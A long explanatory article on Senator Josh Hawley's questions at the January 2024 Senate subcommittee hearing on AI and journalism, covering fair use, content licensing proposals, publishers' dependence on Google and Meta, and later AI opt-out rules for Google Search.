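# Josh Hawley at the January 2024 Senate Hearing on AI and Journalism

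## The hearing and the copyright question before it

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, used a Senate hearing on 10 January 2024 to argue that people whose writing and data go into artificial intelligence systems need rights they can enforce in practice. He also asked a magazine publisher how paid licensing of that material might work. *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans’ Work Products & Images* (2024), his office's press release from the same day, describes his aim as stopping AI companies from harvesting creative work "without fair pay", which is his staff's wording rather than a quotation from him.

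The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: The Future of Journalism", at 2 pm in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Hawley's press office wrote that he "co-chaired" the hearing, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists only Blumenthal as presiding. Still, "co-chaired" does reflect how the two men worked. Blumenthal had called Hawley "my partner in this effort" at an earlier hearing, and they had written a plan for AI legislation together.

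Four witnesses testified:

- Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes *The New Yorker*, *Vogue* and *Wired*.
- Danielle Coffey, president of the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of more than 2,200 news, magazine and digital publishers.
- Curtis LeGeyt, president of the National Association of Broadcasters, who spoke for what LeGeyt (2024), in *Statement of Curtis LeGeyt*, put at "thousands" of local television and radio stations.
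- Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York and a journalist for fifty years, who came on behalf of no industry body.

Nobody from an AI company was on the panel. Three of the four witnesses spoke for businesses that own news content, and only the fourth, Jarvis, was likely to dispute their case.

### How training copies an article

Training a language model starts with collecting text. A program called a crawler visits web pages and saves their contents, either for the AI company itself or for a public archive, such as Common Crawl, from which the company downloads them. Engineers remove menus, advertisements and duplicate text, then split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software gives the model a stretch of tokens, has it predict the next one, and compares the prediction with the actual next token. The software then slightly adjusts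 the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text.

A news article is copied onto the crawler's disk, into the cleaned dataset, and into the computer's memory during training, all before anyone asks a chatbot a question. Coffey (2024) says in *Statement of Danielle Coffey* that developers also get articles from behind paywalls.

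It is harder to determine whether the finished model still contains the article. A model is a file of numbers, but it sometimes produces passages identical or nearly identical to its training text, which the industry calls regurgitation. OpenAI (2024), in a blog post on journalism, called this a rare bug that is more common when the same passage appears on many websites. The New York Times makes a broader claim in its lawsuit against the company, alleging that the parameters themselves hold "memorized" copies of its work, according to Akin Gump's *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023).

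Chatbots can also use journalism without being trained on it. A system connected to search can fetch an article when a user asks a question and summarize it, a technique called retrieval or grounding. A publisher may therefore object to the copying for training, the copies inside the model, the chatbot's output, or the live fetching, and a deal that covers one of these need not cover the others.

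### Fair use, and why a licence depends on it

A content licence is permission from a copyright owner to use a work, usually for a fee. US law gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, so a company that copies an article without a licence infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The disputed exception is fair use, which allows certain uses without permission or payment. If training is fair use, an AI company owes publishers nothing for it and signs deals only when it wants something extra, such as a private archive. If training is not fair use, publishers could claim damages for each unlicensed article, which gives them leverage in negotiating licences.

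The Copyright Act requires judges to weigh four factors in fair use cases. Suppose a newspaper spends six months investigating a hospital's billing and publishes a 3,000-word story behind a paywall, and an AI company trains a model on it.

The statute's first factor is the purpose and character of the use. The company sells its chatbot, and commercial use tends to count against a copier. But the company used the story's text to adjust a model and did not republish it, which its lawyers would call transformative, meaning that the copy serves a new purpose. Judges also consider the nature of the work. They generally allow more copying from factual writing than from fiction, which helps the company, though a long investigation contains plenty of original phrasing and structure.

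Taking the whole article weighs in the newspaper's favour, but it isn't decisive. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York accepted Google's scanning of entire library books, because Google showed searchers only snippets.

The remaining factor is the effect on the market for the work, which publishers emphasize most. A reader who gets the substance of the hospital story from a chatbot may never pay for the newspaper. In TechTarget's *OpenAI's fair use claim against The New York Times lawsuit*, the analyst Mark Beccue argued that the Times has a strong reason to protect its articles because people pay for them. Publishers also say they lose licence fees. That claim is circular, since a publisher loses a fee only if the law entitled it to one, but every deal an AI company signs strengthens the case that a market for such licences exists.

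The law gives no formula for combining the four fair use factors. Market harm is only one of them, though it often weighs heavily. Lynch went further than the statute when he told the senators, in testimony that Axios previewed, that a use with an adverse effect on the market is clearly not fair.

Copyright protects an article's expression, meaning its wording and the way the writer selected and arranged the material, but not the facts. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that facts are unprotected no matter how much work went into gathering them. If the investigation found that the hospital had overcharged 4,000 patients, any rival newspaper or chatbot may report that figure in its own words the next morning. Jarvis (2024) pointed out in *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* that the first federal copyright statute, of 1790, covered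 only charts, maps and books, not newspapers.

The expensive part of the hospital story is finding out about the 4,000 patients, but copyright lets anyone use that information. Copyright does protect the article's sentences, and an AI company has to copy all of them to train on the article, even if its chatbot never repeats one. The publishers' legal claim is therefore strongest against the copying, while much of the commercial damage they fear would come from chatbots that relay the facts accurately in new words.

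### Why the hearing came in January 2024

Two weeks before the hearing, on 27 December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's major investor, in federal court in Manhattan. The newspaper alleged that the companies had trained ChatGPT and other products on millions of its articles. It put its losses in the billions of dollars but, according to Bloomberg's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023), did not specify how much money it wanted.

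TIME's *Experts Warn Congress of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024) lists two earlier suits against AI companies. Three visual artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, and a judge had since dismissed parts of their case. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI and Meta that July. But the Times was the most prominent plaintiff so far, and the hearing was about its industry.

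OpenAI replied on 8 January, two days before the hearing. It wrote that training on publicly available internet material is fair use and called the lawsuit "without merit". It also offered publishers a way to block its crawlers from their sites, and described this opt-out as good citizenship rather than a legal duty. The Times had used it in August 2023. Opting out prevents later collection but does not affect articles already used in training.

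A few publishers had made deals instead. The Associated Press gave OpenAI access to part of its archive in return for use of the company's products, TIME reported, and the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to let ChatGPT summarise its articles with links and attribution. As described, only the Associated Press deal was mainly about training material. OpenAI's talks with the Times, which OpenAI said went on until 19 December, had focused on showing current articles in ChatGPT. So by signing a deal with a publisher, an AI company was not necessarily admitting that training requires payment.

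OpenAI gave a further reason for paying little. It wrote that news as a whole was "a tiny slice" of its training data and that no single source, including the Times, mattered much to what its models learned. If this is right, publishers could win the fair use argument and still be paid little for their articles. Coffey disagreed, citing an analysis commissioned by her own association as evidence that AI developers had taken in a significant amount of quality news. Each side had an obvious interest in its answer. Even a small share of the data could be worth a great deal if careful, edited prose improves a model more than the same amount of ordinary web text does.

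The industry's finances made all of this more urgent. TIME cited Northwestern University researchers who found that the United States had lost nearly a third of its newspapers and nearly two-thirds of its newspaper journalism jobs since 2005. The decline began long before chatbots, and publishers blamed much of it on search engines and social networks. Many saw AI companies as the next firms to profit from their reporting without sharing the revenue.

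### The Blumenthal–Hawley hearings and the other kind of licence

The subcommittee had been holding hearings under the heading "Oversight of A.I." since 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified. Hawley was interested in lawsuits that day. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), published by his Senate office, quotes him asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted a federal private right of action, which lets an injured person go to court without waiting for a government agency. A second hearing, on principles for regulation, followed on 25 July, and a third on 12 September, with witnesses from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and Boston University.

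Just before the September hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page framework of principles for AI legislation. The framework, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), has five parts. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with a new independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents, and the body could audit them.

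Under the rest of the framework, victims could sue AI companies for harms such as breaches of privacy. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. The senators had already put the Section 230 change into a bill in June 2023. The United States would restrict exports of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential information about their training data, and companies would notify consumers when using AI to make decisions about them. AI products for children would face special limits.

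The framework does not mention copyright. The closest provision is the duty to disclose training data, because a publisher that knows what a company copied can more easily demand payment for it. But Blumenthal and Hawley presented disclosure as a way to protect users and help researchers, and they proposed no fee for using anyone's work.

The word "licensing" changed meaning between September and January. In the framework it meant the government's permission to develop a powerful AI model, while at the journalism hearing it mostly meant a publisher's permission to use an article. The two are almost unrelated, since an AI company could hold a government licence for its model and still owe the Times for its archive. The senators' language makes them easy to confuse. Blumenthal listed "license requirements" among the framework's virtues in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Senator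 Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), and in January he opened the hearing by proposing licences for content alongside the AI framework. Hawley's support for government licences in 2023 is therefore no evidence that he wanted AI companies to pay for news; evidence for that has to come from what he said about content.

### The surviving record

The best source for Hawley's words is the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), which is 90 pages long (Serial No. J-118-49). The Government Publishing Office issued it and carries it on GovInfo, its online library. The committee also posted written testimony from all four witnesses. Witnesses prepare these statements in advance, so they are good evidence of a witness's position but not of what anyone said at the hearing.

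After the hearing, senators sent questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing. The committee's page links to answers from Lynch, Coffey and LeGeyt but not from Jarvis. The written questions preserve Hawley's exact wording. *Questions for the Record* (Lynch, 2024) shows that his first written question to Lynch was whether Google, Meta and other social media companies supplied much of Condé Nast's online traffic.

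Hawley's press release quotes him directly, though his staff chose the passages and cut words from them. Reporters quoted the witnesses more than they quoted him.

Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), a ten-page memo from the day after the hearing, is a shorter guide to the questioning. The law firm's staff paraphrased the senators' remarks in bullet points, many of them in the first person, so they look like direct quotations. In the press release Hawley talks about journalists, bloggers and "the working mom at home", but the memo has only a line about practical steps to help people protect their work, data and rights. The memo is useful for who asked what, and roughly in what terms, but it is not a reliable source for Hawley's exact words. Its list of participants is also doubtful. It names eleven senators, who match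 the subcommittee's full roster in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the transcript of the September 2023 hearing, but the memo reports remarks from only six of them.

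## What Hawley argued and asked at the hearing

Hawley's opening statement was mostly about the general public, with journalists as one group among several. According to Akin Gump's paraphrase, he said the enthusiasts at the AI hearings so far tended to work in the Senate's building or lobby there, while people elsewhere worried about jobs, privacy and their children. He said he had yet to meet a Missourian who supported AI without reservation.

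He then said that AI was "contributing to the monopolization in this country of information, of data", according to Bend Bulletin's *Senate Judiciary Committee seeks to build new framework* (2024). He did not want two or three companies to control the news, and he did not think the biggest companies in the world should be able to "gobble up your data" just because they wanted to. These two complaints call for different remedies. If AI companies paid for every article they used, two or three of them could still end up controlling the news. A rule that makes data expensive might even help the largest companies, since they can best afford it. And a start-up with five employees that copies someone's work without asking has done the same thing as Google on a smaller scale.

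Hawley objected to AI companies' reading of fair use, the doctrine they cite to justify copying without payment. He said that if their reading prevailed, fair use would be "the exception that swallows the rule". He called it "the mouse that ate the elephant" and added, "We're not going to have any copyright law left." Complete Music Update's *US Congress told to clarify AI training is not fair use* (2024) quotes these remarks from the legal news service Law360.

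Taken literally, this is an exaggeration. Even if courts decide that all training is fair use, nobody may reprint *The New Yorker* and sell it, and a chatbot that reproduces a whole article may still infringe copyright. In his written testimony, LeGeyt described a well-known AI system that, when asked for the latest news in Parkersburg, West Virginia, produced stories copied nearly word for word from the website of a local station, WTAP-TV. The station could object to that output whatever the courts decide about training. But Hawley had a point about quantity, because fair use has traditionally covered things like quotation, parody and classroom copying, and a single training run copies far more than any of these.

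He also asked how "normal people" could enforce their rights, naming journalists, bloggers and "the working mom at home", according to remarks his office published that day. Copyright law makes this difficult for them. A blogger owns the copyright in a post as soon as she writes it, but in the United States she generally has to register the work before suing over it. If she registers only after the copying began, she usually loses the right to repayment of her lawyer's fees and to statutory damages, which are set by law and need no proof of loss. She can then recover only her actual loss, which for one blog post might be a few dollars, too little to justify going to court.

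### His three oral questions

In Akin Gump's wording, Hawley first asked Lynch how to establish a licensing framework for AI that respects existing copyright law. According to an Ars Technica report, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *At Senate AI hearing, news executives fight against “fair use” claims* (2024), he asked what legislation might fix the problem. (Condé Nast, Lynch's company, owns Ars Technica, as the article discloses.) Lynch replied that Congress only needed to clarify that using publishers' content for training and output is not fair use, and "then the free market will take care of the rest". He pointed to the music business, where collecting bodies license the work of enormous numbers of songwriters.

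Hawley then asked about deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with software to show a person doing or saying something they never did. Barrett Media's *NAB CEO Curtis LeGeyt* describes the question as being about a possible ban. LeGeyt said the subcommittee was "absolutely right to prioritize this issue", because local presenters have little to rely on except their audience's trust. But he did not endorse a ban, and warned that some manipulated images are protected expression. His written testimony described one case in which someone had turned a routine conversation between two television anchors into a racist and antisemitic rant, and the station had to sue the platform in federal court to get the video removed. In another, people had repeatedly used the voice and image of Jorge Ramos, a Univision journalist, to advertise dubious financial services and sexual enhancement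 products.

Hawley was again concerned with people who have no broadcaster to support them. He described living in fear that someone could manipulate a picture of you and ruin your reputation, and he dismissed the idea of suing: "Most people don't have money for that." But deepfakes are mostly a separate problem from AI training, since a law against fake videos of news anchors would not help a newspaper whose archive an AI company had copied.

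Finally, Hawley asked whether AI companies accepted that they should pay for content. Lynch said the companies read fair use so broadly that they saw no need to pay. He said Condé Nast had received no licence fees or other compensation from them, and that some had approached it about deals but started from the position that they should not have to pay. LeGeyt said it was hard to generalize across the companies, but that many took this view.

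Lynch's answer doesn't describe the whole market, though he was in a position to know what AI companies had told Condé Nast. OpenAI already had deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, and the Bend Bulletin article cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI was offering other publishers as little as $1 million to $5 million a year. The companies' position was closer to saying that they didn't owe publishers payment but might pay for something. Condé Nast later signed with OpenAI, even though Congress had not passed the clarification Lynch wanted.

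### How Lynch's remedy would work

Lynch's written testimony, which InPublishing's *Roger Lynch testifies* reprints in full, gives the details of the proposal. Congress would first declare that fair use does not cover copyrighted work used "in conjunction with commercial Gen AI", so an AI company would need the owner's permission. Judges would then no longer weigh the four fair use factors in each training case. The word "commercial" seems to leave room for academic research, but it would also cause disputes. For example, if a nonprofit trains a model and gives it away, and a bank then builds a product on it, it is unclear whether the nonprofit needed a licence.

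Without the declaration, an AI company that rejects a publisher's price can train on the articles anyway and argue fair use if the publisher sues. Lynch said more than 20 such lawsuits were pending and that the companies were counting on the expense and delay. With the declaration, the company would have to leave the articles out of its training data or risk damages, which can reach $150,000 per registered work for deliberate infringement. The publisher could therefore ask for a higher price, even though Congress had said nothing about price.

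Large owners would then negotiate for themselves. The Decoder's *Journalism professor Jeff Jarvis says we need to "rethink copyright"* called Lynch's position "mandatory licensing", which can mean either that AI companies must get a licence or that owners must grant one. The second is a compulsory licence, usually at a rate that a public body sets. Lynch wanted only the first, so a publisher under his plan could still refuse to deal. The Decoder corrected its article on a related point after the News/Media Alliance objected that it and the broadcasters wanted "marketplace licensing" and already had sufficient rights.

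Small owners would need a collective licence, since no AI company will negotiate separately with a million bloggers. In music, songwriters authorize a body such as ASCAP or BMI to license public performances of their songs. A radio station or bar pays that body for permission to play everything in its catalogue, and the body deducts its costs and divides the rest among its members. Lynch also mentioned the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses text, and the image libraries Shutterstock and Getty Images.

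Music licensing is an awkward model for a plan that leaves everything to the free market, because selling competing songwriters' work through one body at one price raises antitrust problems. ASCAP and BMI have operated since 1941 under settlements with the Justice Department, and a federal judge can set the fee if they and a customer can't agree on one. A collecting body for news might need similar supervision, which could require more from Congress or the courts than Lynch's answer suggested.

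Suppose, as an invented example, that AI companies pay $10 million a year for a collective licence covering text. The collecting body keeps 10% for administration and divides the remaining $9 million according to how much material each owner supplied. A local newspaper that supplied 0.01% of the material would receive $900, and a blogger who supplied a thousandth as much as the newspaper would receive 90 cents. For the newspaper to receive $90,000, which might pay for a reporter, AI companies would have to pay $1 billion a year.

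The body could weight the shares to pay more for carefully edited reporting than for forum posts, but somebody would then have to decide what each kind of writing is worth. LeGeyt said the average television station spent more than $3 million a year on news between 2013 and 2018. A collective licence would do little for a newsroom of that size unless the pool were enormous or the weighting very generous.

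### Objections to making AI companies license news

Jarvis told the senators that journalists rely on fair use every day. He worried that licensing all content for all uses would set precedents that affect them too, according to Weiss in *No excuse for AI to pilfer news content, media tells Senate*. In his written testimony, Jarvis said that the Post Office Act of 1792 let newspapers exchange copies for free, and that papers employed "scissors editors" to reprint one another's articles. He also wrote that in 1933 newspaper publishers threatened to stop printing programme listings, and so got radio broadcasters to agree to air only two news updates a day and to buy their news from the newspapers' wire services. Jarvis saw the demand for AI licences as the same industry defending itself against another new medium.

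Some of what Jarvis wanted to protect doesn't depend on fair use, since reporters may already reuse the facts in a rival's scoop. They do need fair use to quote from a leaked memo or show a clip of a film they are criticizing. Lynch's wording would not affect either use, since it covers only commercial generative AI. That answers the immediate objection, but not the worry that once Congress excludes one use from fair use, other industries will ask it to exclude the uses they dislike.

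Jarvis also argued that a machine should have the same right as a journalist to read, learn and use what it has learned. Lynch called this a false analogy and said that AI models keep complete copies of the works they train on. That isn't true of every model, though models do memorize some passages. Lynch could have rejected the analogy without that claim, because a person can read a magazine without copying it, while a company has to copy the text to train on it, and copyright law is about copying.

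The most direct objection to Hawley's argument is that licensing would hurt small and open-source developers. OpenAI can pay a publisher several million dollars a year, but a university group releasing a free model probably can't. If only the richest companies can afford good training data, licensing will produce the concentration that Hawley complained about. Lynch inadvertently supported this point when he explained why opt-outs are useless. The big companies had already trained their models, he said, so opting out would only "prevent a new competitor from training new models to compete with them". A licence fee that a new competitor can't afford has the same effect. Congress could soften the problem by exempting small developers or tying fees to revenue, as long as large companies couldn't avoid the fees by having a small one train their models.

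Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that works on copyright and internet policy, objected for different reasons in *Oversight of AI* (2024), a letter to Blumenthal and Hawley. The group supported the senators' AI framework, including the Section 230 change, but urged Congress not to write new copyright law for news. It expected courts to find that AI training is fair use and thought existing law could deal with outputs that infringe. It argued that any change to fair use would affect all creators and that the largest publishers would gain most from paid deals. To help smaller newsrooms, it preferred tax credits for hiring and for advertising in local news, easier access to nonprofit status, or a fund that large technology companies would have to pay into.

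When advised to wait for the courts, Lynch told Blumenthal that many small publishers could go out of business before the appeals ended. He was right about the delay, at least. Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the fair use question was still before the courts nearly three years later. But a statute alone would not have rescued small publishers, since they would still have had to find a buyer or join a collective licence that did not yet exist.

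The other industry witnesses were less eager for legislation than Lynch. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether licensing needed a new law, LeGeyt said it might be premature, and Coffey said current law gave adequate protection, though she saw room for Congress to act. Santoni Vicens (2024), in *The future of journalism*, found it somewhat surprising that witnesses were slowing the senators down. They had a good tactical reason to do so, because publishers were telling judges that the law already required a licence, and asking Congress to impose one could look like an admission that it didn't.

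Nearly two years after the hearing, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) argued in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that licensing could never supply enough text for the leading language models. Meta used 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3. Sag and Peter Yu calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write that much. Even then, the text would lack the variety a general-purpose model needs. The publishers large enough to be worth negotiating with have too little text, even combined. The rest of the web belongs to millions of people, and any one person's contribution to a model is worth almost nothing.

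Sag doesn't think a collective licence would solve this. ASCAP knows which songs get played, so it can pay their writers and skip anyone who has earned less than its minimum of $1 for direct deposit or $100 for a cheque. He argues that nobody can reliably tell with current technology which articles shaped a chatbot's answer, so a collecting body for AI would have to divide its money equally among everyone with a claim, including people who had once written a social media post. Most shares would cost more to send than they were worth. In the invented example above, the body avoided the tracing problem by paying for material supplied rather than used, but the blogger still got only 90 cents, less than either of ASCAP's minimums.

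Rights owners dispute that licensing is unworkable. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, accuses developers of putting speed to market ahead of copyright compliance and then claiming fair use to escape responsibility. LeGeyt told Hirono that broadcasters had long negotiated content licences with cable and satellite systems, so complexity was a poor excuse. These replies are convincing for large publishers, and Sag agrees that deals with them are possible. The replies are less convincing on his point about the millions of owners who belong to no organization. Nordic countries have handled this problem in other fields by letting a representative body license the work of non-members too, unless they object. Doing the same for AI would take a much longer statute than Lynch's one-line clarification.

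Training need not be free even if Sag is right about scale. Congress could require developers to train on less text, or charge them a levy and spend it on journalism without tracing whose articles they used. Sag says the practical difficulty doesn't settle whether training should be fair use. He also sees a better case for licences when a chatbot fetches current articles to answer a question, because its answer may quote or closely paraphrase them. Licensing current articles this way may well be worth more to a newspaper than licensing its archive.

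The remedy Hawley asked Lynch about would work best for companies like Condé Nast, which is a problem for Hawley. The "working mom at home" would get very little money from it. She would also get little control unless she could refuse permission and check whether AI companies complied.

### How far Hawley committed himself

The Decoder reported that Blumenthal and Hawley agreed that AI companies should compensate media outlets. In support, it quoted Blumenthal, who said payment is "morally right" and "legally required". Hawley's press office used the phrase "without fair pay", but in the direct quotations it chose, Hawley talks about people protecting their work and vindicating their rights, and doesn't mention payment or publishers.

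Hawley's questions to Lynch are only modest evidence that he favored licensing. Asking how to set up a licensing framework suggests some sympathy for the idea, but senators also ask friendly witnesses to explain their proposals without adopting them, and the two accounts of the question differ. His "mouse that ate the elephant" remark is much stronger evidence. Someone who thinks the companies' reading of fair use would destroy copyright presumably thinks they need permission for at least some of what they copy, and owners usually charge for permission. Still, he could have held that view and left the matter to the courts, as Public Knowledge wanted, instead of supporting the act of Congress that Lynch was asking for.

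At the hearing, Hawley promoted the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which he and Blumenthal had introduced in June 2023. It would have removed the immunity that Section 230 gives online services in cases involving their use or provision of generative AI. Someone whom a chatbot had falsely accused of a crime could then have sued the company without first arguing about whether Section 230 applied. But the bill would not have made anyone pay for training on copyrighted work. Section 230 has always had an exception for intellectual property, so it neither limits nor expands copyright law. The New York Times could sue OpenAI for copyright infringement without the bill, and had done so two weeks earlier. The obstacle in that case was fair use, which the bill did not address. Hawley's office did not announce a bill of his that dealt with training on copyrighted work until 2025.

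In December 2023 Hawley had tried to pass the Section 230 bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Hawley's press release mentions the objection but not Cruz's reasons. At the hearing Hawley said that AI companies had worked to block the bill, although Blumenthal said AI executives had agreed that Section 230 should not cover their products.

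Hawley's office promoted the bill as a way to give Americans "their day in court". The bill would mainly have removed a defence, so an injured person would still have had to find a lawyer and pay for the case, which Hawley had said most people could not afford. Class actions and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings can help when many people suffer the same harm or one person suffers a large one. They help much less when someone has a single doctored photograph and no provable financial loss.

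## Hawley's written questions about publishers' bargaining power

After the hearing, Hawley sent 17 written questions to Lynch and an identical set of 13 to Coffey and LeGeyt. He used the first questions to argue that publishers are in a weak bargaining position because they depend on Google and Meta for readers and advertising. The next ones added that the companies had trained AI on publishers' work without asking, and that AI would strengthen the companies further and draw away more advertising. He turned to copyright only after this, asking each witness to explain why, not whether, training on published content "is not (or should not be) fair use".

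All three witnesses represented businesses that would gain if AI companies had to pay, and they agreed with Hawley on almost every point. Their figures therefore need checking, though some hold up well.

### Dependence on Google and Meta

Lynch answered that digital publishers rely heavily on search engines, and increasingly on Google. Condé Nast also sells advertising space through Google's technology. When Facebook gave news less prominence in 2023, visits from its links reportedly fell by 80% or more for some publishers. Coffey said overall traffic from Facebook had fallen by 50% in a year. Broadcasters were less exposed because, by LeGeyt's figures, more than 181 million adults watched broadcast television each month. But he said stations had to accept the platforms' terms to reach people online.

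Coffey also cited a study by SparkToro, a market research company, which found that 64.82% of Google searches in 2020, and 77.22% of those on mobile phones, ended without a click to another website. Many searches, such as those for the time in Tokyo, would never have led to a news article, so these figures don't measure how many visitors publishers lost. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes better, later evidence from a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop users of the Chrome browser. AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%, while clicks on sponsored results stayed flat.

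The advertising figures are less consistent. Coffey wrote that Google and Meta took more than 70% of digital advertising revenue, while Lynch wrote that Google, Amazon and Meta took over 60%. Adding Amazon should make the share larger, so the two figures probably measure different markets or years. Coffey also said the platforms kept as much as 70 cents of each advertising dollar, but in a later answer quoted the Justice Department's allegation that Google kept on average a little over 30 cents.

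LeGeyt cited an estimate by BIA Advisory Services, a media consultancy, that local broadcasters lose $1.873 billion a year by providing content to Google Search and Facebook's News Feed. Lynch cited an estimate of $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion a year for news publishers as a whole, by academic researchers and the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy. Both are estimates of what the content is worth to the platforms, and neither includes its value for AI training. In return, Google sends publishers "substantial traffic", as Coffey's own association concedes in a white paper she quoted to Hawley.

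Lynch said Condé Nast always worried about retaliation if it couldn't reach an agreement with a large technology company. He gave no example, but Coffey described what Meta had done when governments tried to make it pay for news. Facebook removed news in Australia in 2021, restoring it the following week after a backlash, and removed it in Canada in 2023. This supports Hawley's point about bargaining, since a company that can do without a deal has more bargaining power. But it is hard to reconcile with the witnesses' estimates, which ran into the billions, because Meta may have removed news because it was worth less to the company than the price. Coffey rejected that explanation and said Canadians did come to Facebook for news.

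Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which has no stake in publishers' revenue, has since accepted much of the argument as it applies to Google. It found that Google handled more than 90% of general searches in the UK, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* (2026). The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) concluded that publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used pages they had made available for search. American publishers have had less success. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed an antitrust case brought by the Helena World Chronicle because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether training on publishers' work could itself be anticompetitive.

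### From market power to fair use

Hawley asked whether AI companies had sought permission to train or "simply" gone ahead. Lynch said it was "abundantly clear" that they had trained on Condé Nast's work without consent. Coffey said developers generally did not ask permission, and that some copied her members' sites directly while others used datasets that third parties had assembled. She called early reports of licensing deals encouraging. LeGeyt said AI companies had approached some broadcasters about licences, often after taking their content, but that he knew of no commercial agreements.

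The answers about whether AI would strengthen the big companies were mostly predictions. LeGeyt argued that Big Tech owned or largely funded most of the businesses developing AI. Coffey quoted the Federal Trade Commission, which had warned the Copyright Office that dominant companies might use their control of computing power and data to entrench themselves, but had not found that any had done so. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, who was not a witness at the hearing, made a similar case to the subcommittee. In the Open Markets Institute's *The Center for Journalism & Liberty at Open Markets Submits Written Testimony*, she says that platforms compete with publishers for readers while also controlling the software that places advertisements.

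Coffey tried to show what the public would lose if more newsrooms closed. One study she cited found that a town's borrowing costs rise by 5 to 11 basis points after its newspaper shuts, or $50,000 to $110,000 a year on $100 million of debt. Another found that factories cut toxic emissions by 29% after newspapers reported on their pollution. These findings are good reasons to pay for journalism, but they don't establish who should pay.

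The argument does not fully apply to OpenAI, which did not control publishers' search traffic or sell their advertising space. Publishers' dependence on Google therefore can't explain why OpenAI trained on their work without paying, but OpenAI's reading of fair use can. Bargaining power is also not one of the four fair use factors. A judge could consider lost readers and advertising as market harm, but would still have to ask whether the copying caused the loss.

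The witnesses differed on this point. Lynch repeated his call for Congress to rule out fair use. Coffey referred Hawley to her association's white paper. LeGeyt called fair use "highly fact-dependent" and hoped that courts would apply it properly, which came close to asking Congress to leave the doctrine alone.

### Why opting out seemed too late or too costly

Hawley asked whether other AI companies offered an opt-out like OpenAI's. Most opt-outs rely on robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it wants to keep out. Coffey said at least 250 leading websites had blocked OpenAI's crawler within three weeks in September 2023. But nothing required a developer to obey the file, and a crawler could hide its identity. She also objected that copyright law normally puts the burden on the person who wants to copy, not on the owner.

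Lynch repeated that opt-outs came too late for models already trained. Google later confirmed part of this. It told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove material already in the models behind its AI search features, though it could keep a publisher's pages out of future fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

The publishers also feared disappearing from Google's search results. Condé Nast let Google's search crawler, Googlebot, through its paywalls so that readers could find its articles. It refused to let Google train AI on them, but Lynch warned that paywalled material could still appear in Google's AI answers, because those answers also drew on search.

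The permission Lynch refused is a setting called Google-Extended. It is an entry in robots.txt that limits what Google may do with pages its crawler collects, though Lynch described it as a bot. Google introduced it on 28 September 2023, according to Search Engine Journal. LeGeyt said broadcasters had worried because Google at first tied blocking its AI products to blocking search, and he acknowledged that the two were now separate. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024) reported that Google added a line to its documentation in February 2024 stating that the setting does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search. Coffey's warning that blocking AI training can also block search was therefore out of date for Google-Extended.

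It was still a fair description of AI answers inside Search. Google's *AI features and your website* treated AI as part of Search, so a publisher could keep its text out of those answers only by using settings that also limited its previews in ordinary results, or by leaving Search altogether.

That changed in 2026. On 3 June the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features without losing their place in ordinary results, and Google began testing a new control the same day. The control reached all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). It covers AI Overviews, the conversational AI Mode and AI features in Google's Discover feed. Google's *Search generative AI control* states that the control does not affect training, so a publisher that wants its pages used only for ordinary search results must still use Google-Extended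 as well.

The British order also forbids Google from ranking a site lower in its ordinary search results for opting out, which addresses one form of the retaliation Lynch feared. Google's legal duty to provide these controls took effect on 3 December 2026, but it has until March 2027 to offer them for individual pages.

A publisher that opts out still gives up any visitors the AI features send. In November 2026 Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" until they could see how many clicks they could lose, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google had until 3 December to give British publishers those figures.

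### What the witnesses offered on regurgitation

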